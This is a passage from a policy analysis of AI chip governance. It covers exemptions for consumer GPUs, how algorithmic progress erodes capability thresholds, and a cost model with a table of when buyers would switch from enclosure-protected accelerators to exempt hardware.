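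Much of the disagreement is about whether an agreement has to control the frontier or a fixed level of capability. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. A network the size of the one that trained Pluralis-8B could then train a model as capable as Grok 4 after about nine years, or in less than four if such networks also grew fivefold a year. Frontier models would have advanced by then, so an exemption for cheap chips might remain safe if the agreement limited the largest training runs, but it might be safe for only a few years if the agreement banned a particular dangerous capability.

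Sytsma recommends using that time to develop defences and to control whatever else an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm. Chatham House would combine limits on training with controls on what people can ask a model to do and on who can use powerful models through the cloud.

Chips from countries outside an agreement may be a bigger gap than gaming cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, whose forecasts predate 2025, estimated that Chinese buyers could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. Those GPUs would be enough to train a model like GPT-4 quickly, but they would probably provide no more than about a fifth of the computing power that China could get from its own AI chips.

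### Would a mandate push buyers to exempt chips?

An enclosure makes protected hardware more expensive, which gives buyers a reason to switch to exempt hardware. Let b be the cost burden, and let l be the share of useful work per dollar that a buyer loses by switching. The same work costs 1 + b times the original price on protected hardware and 1/(1 − l) times that price on exempt hardware. The buyer gains by switching only if

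b > l/(1 − l)

When the loss is small, switching to exempt accelerators saves the buyer money only if the burden is roughly larger than the loss. With a burden of 2 percent and a loss of 30 percent, work that previously cost $100 million would cost $102 million on protected accelerators and $143 million on exempt ones. At that loss, the buyer would have no financial reason to switch unless the burden exceeded 43 percent.

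| Exempt alternative | Efficiency lost | Burden at which switching pays |
|---|---|---|
| A similar chip, 5 percent slower at the same price | 5% | 5.3% |
| The example above | 30% | 43% |
| The same chips in eight groups over the internet | 33% | 50% |
| The same chips in 10,000 groups over the internet | 83% | 500% |

The last two rows count only the learning lost by training separately and leave out time spent waiting for data.

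Consumer cards complicate the test because they already seem to offer more speed per dollar than flagships. An RTX 5090 has about a sixth of a B200's speed, but its launch price was a sixteenth of the B200's, so it offered 2.7 times as much speed per dollar. IAPS put the advantage at three to six times. Large developers still buy flagships, so the drawbacks of consumer cards must outweigh this advantage. Consumer cards have less memory, and a buyer needs many more of them, along with more servers, cables and power. Nvidia's driver licence also prohibits their use in data centres.

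A flagship is the better buy only if these drawbacks cancel out at least 62.7 percent of the consumer cards' speed per dollar. Adding 2 percent to the flagship's cost raises that threshold to 63.5 percent. Only buyers whose losses fall between those two figures would switch to consumer cards, which fits Sytsma's point that higher costs affect actors who are already close to the margin.

The risk is greater just below the threshold, where a manufacturer can offer almost the same chip without an enclosure. If the enclosure adds 12.5 percent to the price of a gaming card, as calculated earlier, an unprotected version that is 11 percent slower would give about the same performance per dollar at the original price. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting the threshold where few products compete closely, or by requiring cheaper protection for chips just below it.

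The test also assumes that buyers care only about cost. A developer who wants to hide a training run may be willing to pay $143 million instead of $102 million to avoid a guarantee processor. Cheaper enclosures would not stop that developer. To catch the run, inspectors would have to notice the purchase of thousands of exempt cards or the electricity they use.
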